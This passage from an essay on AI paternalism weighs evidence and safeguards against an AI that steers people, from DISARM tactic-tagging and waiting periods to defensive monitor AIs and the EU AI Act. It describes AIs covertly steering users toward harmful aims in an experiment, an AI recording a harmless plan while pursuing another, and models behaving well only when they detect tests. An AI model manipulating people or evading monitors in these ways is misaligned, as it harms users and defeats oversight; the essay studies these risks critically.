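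Later research is more mixed. Stanford SCALE's November review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), found 52 papers that could separate cause from effect, up from 20 in March, and warned against generalising broadly from them. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. The March review (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, 2026) noted that much of the research then available covered only short-term outcomes, sometimes from a single 20-minute session.

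In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), the economist David Deming is somewhat more optimistic about learning with AI after reading more than 75 studies. In January, he had found only a few good studies, which clearly showed harm from AI without guardrails. He had compared learning with AI to Odysseus untying himself from the mast, because the answer is always available and very tempting. He recommends that people restrain themselves in advance.

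These studies support McCord's claim that people learn less when a machine does their thinking. They don't show that adults lose judgment they already have, and a mathematics test is a poor guide to whether someone can decide what matters in her own life. McCord also cites a 2025 study in which experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI assistants while believing they were faster. That is evidence that people can misjudge how much a tool helps them, but it doesn't show that they have lost a skill.

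Losing the habit of asking what they want is riskier for people than losing a skill such as long division, because it leaves them with nothing to check their adviser against. People have given up many skills without much harm, and those who can no longer divide can still check one calculator against another. McCord adds that a bad adviser would exploit the habit of deferring to a good one. He expects the damage to be unequal, because people brought up to deliberate will use AI as a tool while others will let it decide for them.

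Relying on the AI need not have these effects if it leaves the important part of the work to the person. A patient could have the AI gather the survival figures, then tell it in her own words why she is inclined to refuse. The schools' results give some reason to prefer this to a finished recommendation, although in the largest experiment described here, hints did no more than prevent a loss.

### One adviser for everyone

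An AI that damaged nobody's judgment could still leave a society less able to learn. Koralus argues that science and markets work because many people try different things, see what happens and adjust, without a central body deciding the answer. He cares more about this ability to adapt than about whether a particular default is correct today. If one system nudges a whole country, the same model of how the world works shapes everyone's experience, and people get fewer chances to discover that the model is wrong.

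Koralus gives the example of pensions. For much of the twentieth century, many employees had pensions based on their final salary, so it was sensible to accept whatever the employer provided. When those schemes changed, people who had never needed to plan for retirement had to start. Automatic enrolment helped them, but many default plans put their money into index funds, which follow the market. Koralus mentions fears that too much index investing could make markets less stable or economies less innovative. If that happened, the default would have helped create conditions in which it no longer worked.

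Doctors learn from patients who refuse a treatment. If 20 patients in 100 decline an operation, doctors can follow them and may find that many do well without it. If an AI persuades all but one in every 100 to accept, a hospital needs 20 times as many patients to observe the same number of refusals.

People who rely on the same adviser also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong about a new drug, while a single AI that replaced them would have only a 2 per cent chance. On average, 100 doctors would be wrong, compared with the equivalent of 20 under the AI. But there would be a 2 per cent chance that the AI gave every patient the wrong advice, leaving no better-advised patients to compare them with. For most drugs, the lower average error would be a good reason to use the AI. If a mistake could not be undone, though, the small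 chance of wrong advice for everyone might matter more.

Defenders of a central system could reply that a superhuman AI would learn faster than any crowd, because it could notice every unusual outcome and run proper experiments instead of waiting for patients to disagree with it. This is probably the best answer to Koralus, and a strong one where everybody agrees on what a good result is. He replies that central systems are not guaranteed to adapt as decentralised ones do. He thinks letting an AI revise both its model of the world and its values would mean giving up a great deal of democratic control. Companies would also have more to gain by gaming a single set of criteria, and some already tailor web pages to appear in ChatGPT's answers.

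### Would open force be more respectful?

If steering can override people as thoroughly as force, which of them treats people better? Suppose a government made the operation compulsory for everyone with the heart condition. The 20 patients for whom the operation was bad would know what they wanted, what had happened to them and who was responsible. They could go to court, tell a newspaper or campaign against the law. Under irresistible steering, 19 of those patients would sign the form and might well thank the AI.

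Koralus argues that personalised steering is especially hard to contest because people who see different things, such as a warning label shown to one person but not another, have no shared experience to object to. If an AI nudged everyone differently, their only shared experience might be a notice saying "may contain nudges in the public interest", which he thinks would be as useless as website cookie banners. By contrast, a rule making an operation compulsory would be written in the same words for everybody.

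McCord makes a related point about Hayek, who condemned coercion because it "eliminates an individual as a thinking and valuing person". An adviser that does all of someone's thinking and valuing could eliminate her in the same sense without coercing her. By contrast, a patient forced by law to have surgery may still be certain that she was right to refuse.

Moles argues for nudging over coercion because people welcome chances to strengthen their sense of agency through their actions, and because they learn from doing their duty freely. But he has in mind nudges that are easy to resist. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* warns that superhuman AI could leave people feeling in control when they no longer are. If nobody could resist the AI's nudges, the sense of agency that Moles values would be an illusion.

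Better arguments favor steering over coercion. To force an operation on a patient, somebody has to restrain her or threaten her into accepting it. That is a grave wrong in itself, and even unfair persuasion avoids it. Coercion would also force the operation on the one patient in 20 who would have held out against the AI's steering. And an AI with the power to compel people could do terrible damage if its values were wrong, without having to persuade anyone.

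The right to contest a law can also protect people less than it seems to. The 20 patients would lose a vote against the other 80, and a court might rule in their favour only after the surgeon had operated. People without money or education often can't contest anything. A society that relied on protest to correct its laws would still impose them on people in the meantime.

How much this matters depends on the choice. Saghai thinks that decisions which shape a whole life, including some about reproduction and dying, should be as free as possible from anyone else's control. Even an easily resistible nudge may be too much for such decisions, so neither compulsion nor powerful steering would be acceptable for a patient who is risking death to finish her book. For everyday matters that have little effect on the course of a life, he would let public health authorities use more controlling methods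 than nudges. In such cases, an open rule like a seat-belt law seems better than steering that nobody can resist, because drivers can see how the law restricts them and press for its repeal.

Being open about forcing surgery on the patient does not make it right, but the hospital can usefully compare the AI's nudge with open compulsion. If its doctors would be ashamed to announce that the operation was compulsory, they should not be content with an AI that gets 99 patients in 100 to accept it, unless they know that the patients with reason to refuse are still refusing.

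## What could keep an AI's guidance from overriding people?

A hospital that switched off its AI for talking patients out of well-founded refusals of treatment would also lose the AI's explanations and reminders, and some patients would go on believing the wrong survival figure. Philosophers, designers and lawmakers have proposed ways to keep an AI's help while reducing how much it steers people. A safeguard against a superhuman AI must still work when the AI can predict how people will respond to the safeguard.

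### Telling people that an AI is steering them

The simplest safeguard is a label identifying content as AI-generated. California's SB 1001, one of the "bot or not" laws that Tarsney discusses, requires only this. A label would help someone reading an anonymous product review, but not the heart patient, who already knows she is using the hospital's AI.

Warning people that someone is about to try to persuade them is more useful. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of studies that prepared people for persuasion by warning them or first exposing them to weak arguments. On average, this increased their resistance by about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations, so the typical prepared person was more resistant than roughly 65% of unprepared people.

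Disclosure can also backfire. Smith and colleagues cite research finding that when advisers admit to a conflict of interest, people sometimes still give the biased advice too much weight, or feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust. If the AI tells the patient that the hospital wants it to encourage surgery, refusing might feel like accusing her doctors of bias.

A notice might be even less effective against a default. If Neil Levy is right that people treat a pre-ticked box as a recommendation, a note confirming that the hospital recommends surgery could make the box more effective. That would be fine if the recommendation were sound and the patient weighed it as advice. But the note wouldn't help a patient who keeps the appointment out of inertia, or one who doesn't know about the three months of exhaustion.

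### Exposing the tactics

Smith and colleagues built an interface, DISARM, that shows people how an AI is trying to influence them during a conversation. After the AI's third reply, they see a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with the kind of pressure in its latest message (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small tag marks every reply that uses a manipulative tactic. They can click a tagged reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how the tactic may be affecting them and what hidden aim it may serve.

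The researchers tested DISARM on 488 people in the United States who asked an AI for advice. The researchers had told the AI to secretly steer each person toward something harmful. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a related statement was.

| Average result | Without DISARM (250 people) | With DISARM (238 people) |
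|---|---|---|
| Movement toward the AI's aim (points out of 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Rise in confidence in their own rating (points out of 100) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| How biased they found the advice (out of 7) | 4.3 | 5.6 |

DISARM therefore removed 78 per cent of the AI's effect on beliefs without offering counterarguments or suggesting replies. Both groups knew they were talking to an AI, but knowing this alone did not stop the first group from moving 15 points.

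Most people didn't openly resist the AI. About 40 per cent of the messages from people using DISARM showed no resistance, and under 5 per cent challenged the AI's motives. People argued with its claims about six times as often. Some gave it orders, such as "could you stop pushing the paid apps". People who more often went along with the AI tended to move further toward its aim, but they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

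The AI in this experiment was also restrained in ways that a superhuman persuader might not be. It could use only one tactic per message and each tactic at most three times, and it was instructed to back off when someone resisted.

DISARM also had access to the AI's plans. Before each reply, the AI recorded the tactic and hidden aim it was going to use, and the interface displayed them. When two researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier matched their judgments barely better than chance. A hospital could make its own AI record its plans in the same way, but a superhuman AI might record a harmless plan and follow another. It might also find a tactic that nobody has named and that therefore has no tag.

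The experiment used only harmful aims, so it can't show whether DISARM made people better at telling good advice from bad or just more suspicious. The difference matters to the patient who thinks the operation kills half of those who have it. A truthful AI would need to raise her estimate of survival from 50 per cent to 90, but if she discounted its correction by 78 per cent, as people discounted the harmful advice, her estimate would rise only to about 59 per cent. Researchers could test which effect DISARM has by giving it to people whose AI was correcting a real mistake, and tagging the AI's replies just as often.

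Smith and colleagues also worry about creating a "protective honeypot", in which people see the warnings and assume it is safe to keep talking. They want interfaces to offer ways out, such as switching to another AI or asking a human, and the AI itself to stop when users push back. This seems right, because a patient shouldn't have to defend herself repeatedly against her own hospital's adviser, however good her tools are.

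### Making people wait

Delay gives people time to recover from tiredness or excitement, and perhaps from a persuasive conversation. Besides gun purchases, Grossmann lists abortion, sterilisation, marriage, divorce and adoption among the decisions for which governments have imposed waiting periods. Other laws let people sign a contract at once and cancel it during a cooling-off period.

Grossmann's experiment, in which people set rules for a stranger opening boxes of money, included both kinds of delay. He randomly assigned 2,702 rule-makers to four versions:

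| When the stranger decides | Rule-makers | Average cap on boxes (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 639 | 17.4 |
| After a day | 717 | 17.7 |
| At once, with a chance to revise a day later | 656 | 17.3 |
| At once or after a day, as the rule-maker prefers | 690 | 17.7 |

The differences between these caps are small enough to be due to chance. The rule-makers expected a stranger who waited a day to open about one box fewer, but they didn't give that stranger more freedom. Of the rule-makers who could impose the wait themselves, 39 per cent did, and about two-thirds of those also set a cap. Overall, 78 per cent of this group restricted the stranger in some way, compared with 68 per cent of those who could only set a cap for a stranger deciding at once.

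The game also shows how paternalists may favour delay for the wrong reason. Since one of the 25 boxes wipes out all the winnings, a stranger who opens *n* of these $20 boxes wins, on average,

20*n* × (25 − *n*) / 25 dollars.

This is highest, at $124.80, when 12 or 13 boxes are opened. On average, rule-makers thought the stranger should open only 9.6. Someone with that view would welcome a delay that made strangers more cautious, even if it cost them money and they were happy to take the risk. A hospital that wanted more operations could likewise judge its waiting period by how many refusals it prevented.

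Grossmann studied the people who make rules, so his results don't show whether waiting improves anyone's decisions. He also warns that the results may not apply to more emotional choices, the kind that waiting periods usually cover.

A short wait may not undo AI persuasion. The effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured took months to fade. If it faded at a steady rate, a day would have removed only about 1 per cent of it. It may have faded faster at first, but the heart patient can't wait months for the effect to wear off.

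A wait might still help her if she used it to talk to her daughter or another doctor. The AI would have to stay silent on the subject during that time, or it would have another day to persuade her. The hospital should also apply the same wait to acceptances and refusals, except in emergencies. If only refusals had to wait, the delay would push people toward surgery.

### Asking permission beforehand

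People can also decide in advance how far an AI may steer them. As long as the AI stays within those limits, it is no longer a paternalist.

*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) proposes controls of this kind for AI in extended reality, which adds computer-generated images to what people see or replaces their surroundings. In one example, a person's floating calendar highlights the weeks set aside for recovery and requires them to confirm before overriding a rest day. Users must always be able to consent, withdraw consent, object and override the system. Piumsomboon argues that these powers prevent pressure because they always leave the user a way out.

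That conclusion is too optimistic about a superhuman persuader. Someone will withdraw her consent only if she wants to, and the AI might be able to keep her from wanting to. An expiry date would protect her better than a right to withdraw, because the permission would end without her having to resist the AI's persuasion. She could renew the permission on a plain form that the AI had not written, after a week in which the AI had not mentioned the subject.

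The permission should also be narrow, since one like "Help me stay healthy" could cover almost anything. The patient might instead allow daily reminders about her medicine and a single conversation if she stops taking it, but forbid stories about other patients. She could also have the permission expire after three months. Few people would set permissions in this much detail for every part of their lives, so most would depend on a default, which should probably be that the AI informs people without trying to persuade them.

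Advance consent is hardest to apply when someone changes her mind. Suppose the patient has told the AI to argue with her if she ever tries to stop her treatment. A year later she tries to stop, and when the AI argues, she tells it to be quiet. She had asked for this argument because she expected to resist it. But if she now understands her situation and is thinking clearly, the AI would be overriding a voluntary choice if it kept arguing.

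The AI should therefore stop arguing unless it has independent evidence of a problem such as delirium. If she wanted a firmer commitment, she could specify in advance that her withdrawal would take effect only after a day. Odysseus needed ropes because the Sirens' song would have killed him within minutes. Few patients need such a strict commitment, and an AI should not talk any of them into needing one.

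### Asking questions instead

An AI could ask people questions instead of recommending anything. Koralus proposes this approach, modeled on Socrates, who led people to examine their own views. People may need help to manage the growing number of complicated decisions they face, but if AI systems routinely frame those decisions, people risk living by what Koralus calls "autocomplete for life".

Koralus uses "autonomy" to mean that people's judgments about what is true and what to do are their own. Outside influences don't always threaten this. If someone looks out of the window, sees rain and changes her mind, the weather has influenced her, but the judgment is still hers. Koralus wants AI systems to change people's minds only in ways that preserve this ownership.

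He also doubts that many people would choose to buy an AI that confronted them with gruesome warnings they disliked, so he thinks many personalised nudges make sense only if someone other than the user largely controls the AI. But people might want an AI that asks them good questions.

Unlike notices and delays, asking questions addresses the risk that an AI is acting on a wrong guess about what someone cares about. If the hospital's AI asked the patient what she hoped to do in the next three months, it would learn about her book and have a reason to tell her about the exhaustion.

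But questions can steer as effectively as statements. "Who would miss you most?" and "How would you feel if you never finished the book?" are both fair questions, but each pushes her in a different direction. An AI that could predict her answers could pick a question to lead her to a particular conclusion, and she would feel she had reached it alone. A fact-checker might find nothing to correct, because a question need not assert anything.

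A hospital could reduce this risk by having doctors and former patients write the opening questions, giving every patient the same ones, and letting the AI follow up only on what the patient brought up. The hospital could also track which way patients changed their minds. Suppose that, after talking to the AI, 30 of 100 patients who had been inclined to refuse an operation decided to accept it, while none of the 100 who had been inclined to accept decided to refuse. The facts might favour the operation. But if the standard questions alone changed patients' minds in both directions, the AI's follow-up questions would be the likely cause.

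### A second AI that supplies what is missing

Tarsney proposes adding a second AI to the conversation, a "defensive system" that would check what the first AI said, flag anything misleading and add relevant context. Over time, it would also identify models and organisations that regularly mislead people. Its developers could reward it for leading people to the conclusions they would reach if they investigated the question at length themselves.

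In the hospital, the defensive system might add a line under the AI's message: "Most patients are too tired to concentrate for about three months." This line would supply a fact that the AI had left out, whereas DISARM only shows people that an AI is pressuring them. The defensive system wouldn't have to prove that the AI had intended to hide the fact.

Tarsney would support such systems with three transparency rules. AI-generated content would have to come with the exact version of the model that produced it, the prompt, and the full unedited output, all of which readers could find by scanning a code. The prompt would show if the hospital had told its AI to encourage surgery, but it might show no sign that developers had rewarded the AI during training whenever patients accepted surgery.

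He thinks these rules would be easier to enforce if only a few companies held the most dangerous models, because those companies could check suspicious text against their own records. Enforcement would be much harder if anyone could download such a model.

Tarsney argues that a defensive system would have a natural advantage against an AI much cleverer than itself, because leading people toward what they would believe on reflection is easier than leading them away from it. A liar also has to keep every new lie consistent with the old ones. He adds that great intelligence has not made people irresistibly persuasive. Plato, for example, could not persuade the Syracusans to adopt the political system of his *Republic*, and Einstein could not persuade the world to give up nuclear weapons.

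These examples are not very reassuring, because neither man could hold a private conversation with every citizen. An AI that selects only true statements also has no lies to keep consistent. Tarsney's argument works better for omissions. A defensive system less clever than the hospital's AI could still mention the exhaustion if it had that information. But it couldn't supply a fact that only the superhuman AI had discovered, and it might do little to counter the trust built up over a year of nightly conversations.

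Tarsney would also give the defensive system artificial advantages. It would have full information about the AI it was monitoring, while that AI would know as little as possible about the monitor. The monitor could run thousands of simulated conversations, such as one with a gullible military officer, to see whether the AI took advantage. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. An AI that recognised the simulation could behave well in the test and still exploit a real officer.

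The two systems could also share blind spots. Suppose the hospital's AI leaves out a material fact in 10 of every 100 conversations, and the defensive system catches 8 of those omissions, leaving 2 patients uninformed. If the same company had built both systems from the same model, the defensive system might overlook the same facts, and all 10 patients could remain uninformed.

The defensive system might itself become paternalistic, since it would also choose which facts people see. Tarsney describes his approach as "minimal paternalism". He would not ban misleading messages, but people might have to see notes adding context whether they wanted to or not. He would worry if governments or technology companies attached notes only to content they disliked, but much less if all AI-generated content carried them. He would accept a legally required system only with very strong assurances that its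 training was politically neutral, for example because a random sample of the population rated its answers.

Choosing raters at random might protect people against political bias, but the system could still neglect unusual aims. If 95 in 100 raters cared little about being unable to concentrate for three months, the system might learn not to mention it, and the patient with the book would be no better informed. She would be safer if she could choose the defensive system herself, from an organisation independent of the hospital, and tell it what mattered to her. Because she had asked for its advice and could turn it off, the system would not be paternalistic.

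### The developers' own rules

AI companies also write down how their systems should treat people. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the values Anthropic wants its AI system, Claude, to have. It says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude may voice concerns if it disagrees with what a user wants, but it should still respect the user's wishes. It should also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing, "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

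The constitution says Claude should "basically never" lie to anyone or actively deceive them. It prohibits even white lies, which rules out most well-meant tricks. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to avoid encouraging people to rely on it in ways those people would not endorse on reflection. This is close to Tarsney's test of manipulation, although he applies it to particular choices rather than to dependence.

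Claude's constitution allows some unrequested concern. If a user mentions that his boss will fire him unless he fixes some code, Claude may notice the stress and consider whether to address it. By the broad definition of paternalism used here, even a kind word meant to steer him toward rest would be slightly paternalistic. In practice, the constitution seems to permit such concern as long as Claude doesn't deceive people, moralise to them or override their decisions.

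For the hospital's patients, much would depend on how Claude balanced their wishes against the hospital's. Businesses that build on Claude can make reasonable product decisions without justifying them, and a hospital might regard a pre-ticked form as such a decision. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of the document's ideals.

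*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's *Model Spec* as a formal framework for how the company's models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promised not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for undermining human autonomy. The promise covers both how people are influenced and whether the result undermines their autonomy.

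OpenAI made no exception in that sentence for manipulation with a good purpose, but it didn't settle whether a gentle, well-meant nudge is manipulation. It is also unclear whether "targeted or scaled" applies to manipulation as well as exclusion. If it does, the promise might not cover a chatbot that manipulated one patient by accident, but it should cover a hospital that set out to steer thousands.

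### The European ban and its threshold of harm

Companies can rewrite their own rules, and Bengio and colleagues note that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is law. Article 5(1)(a), which appears in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

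Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *Prohibited practices* that these conditions must all be met. The ban therefore covers influence only when both the process and the outcome meet its conditions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. That fits the reference to a technique's effect but is harder to reconcile with the word "purposefully".

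The table applies all three rules to the heart patient, supposing in each case that the rule covers the hospital's AI.

| May the AI do this? | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's promise | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say once that it disagrees with her refusal, then pass the refusal on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lie to her about the risks, if the operation then serves her own aims | Almost never | Not if the lie is manipulation | Yes, because she suffers no significant harm |
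| Leave out the three months of exhaustion, so that she never finishes her book | Not if this actively deceives her | Not if the omission is manipulation | Not if the omission is a manipulative or deceptive technique and losing the book is a significant harm |

The middle row shows how much room Article 5(1)(a) leaves for benevolent manipulation, though other laws, such as those on medical consent, may still forbid the lie. A lawmaker might reasonably limit an outright ban to serious harm, since a broader ban could cover every advertisement that exaggerates a little. But with this threshold, the article allows an AI to deceive people as long as it is right about what is good for them, which a superhuman AI often would be.

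Somebody also has to decide what counts as harm. A regulator who looked only at the patient's health might conclude that the operation had helped her, because she would probably live longer. But by her own standards, she might have lost what she most wanted to do with her life. If regulators ignored that loss, the ban would let an AI use deception to impose the regulators' idea of a good life on her, which would be hard paternalism even though the AI used no force.

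Proving that an AI had changed someone's decision would also be difficult. Suppose 60 in 100 patients accept the operation after reading an ordinary leaflet, and 80 in 100 similar patients accept it after talking to the AI. About 20 of the second group probably accepted because of the AI, but nobody could tell which 20, and each of them might sincerely insist that she would have accepted anyway. Article 5(1)(a) also covers distorting the behaviour of a group, so a regulator might be able to rely on the difference between 60 and 80, but only if the hospital had given some patients just the leaflet or had recorded what similar patients chose before the AI arrived.
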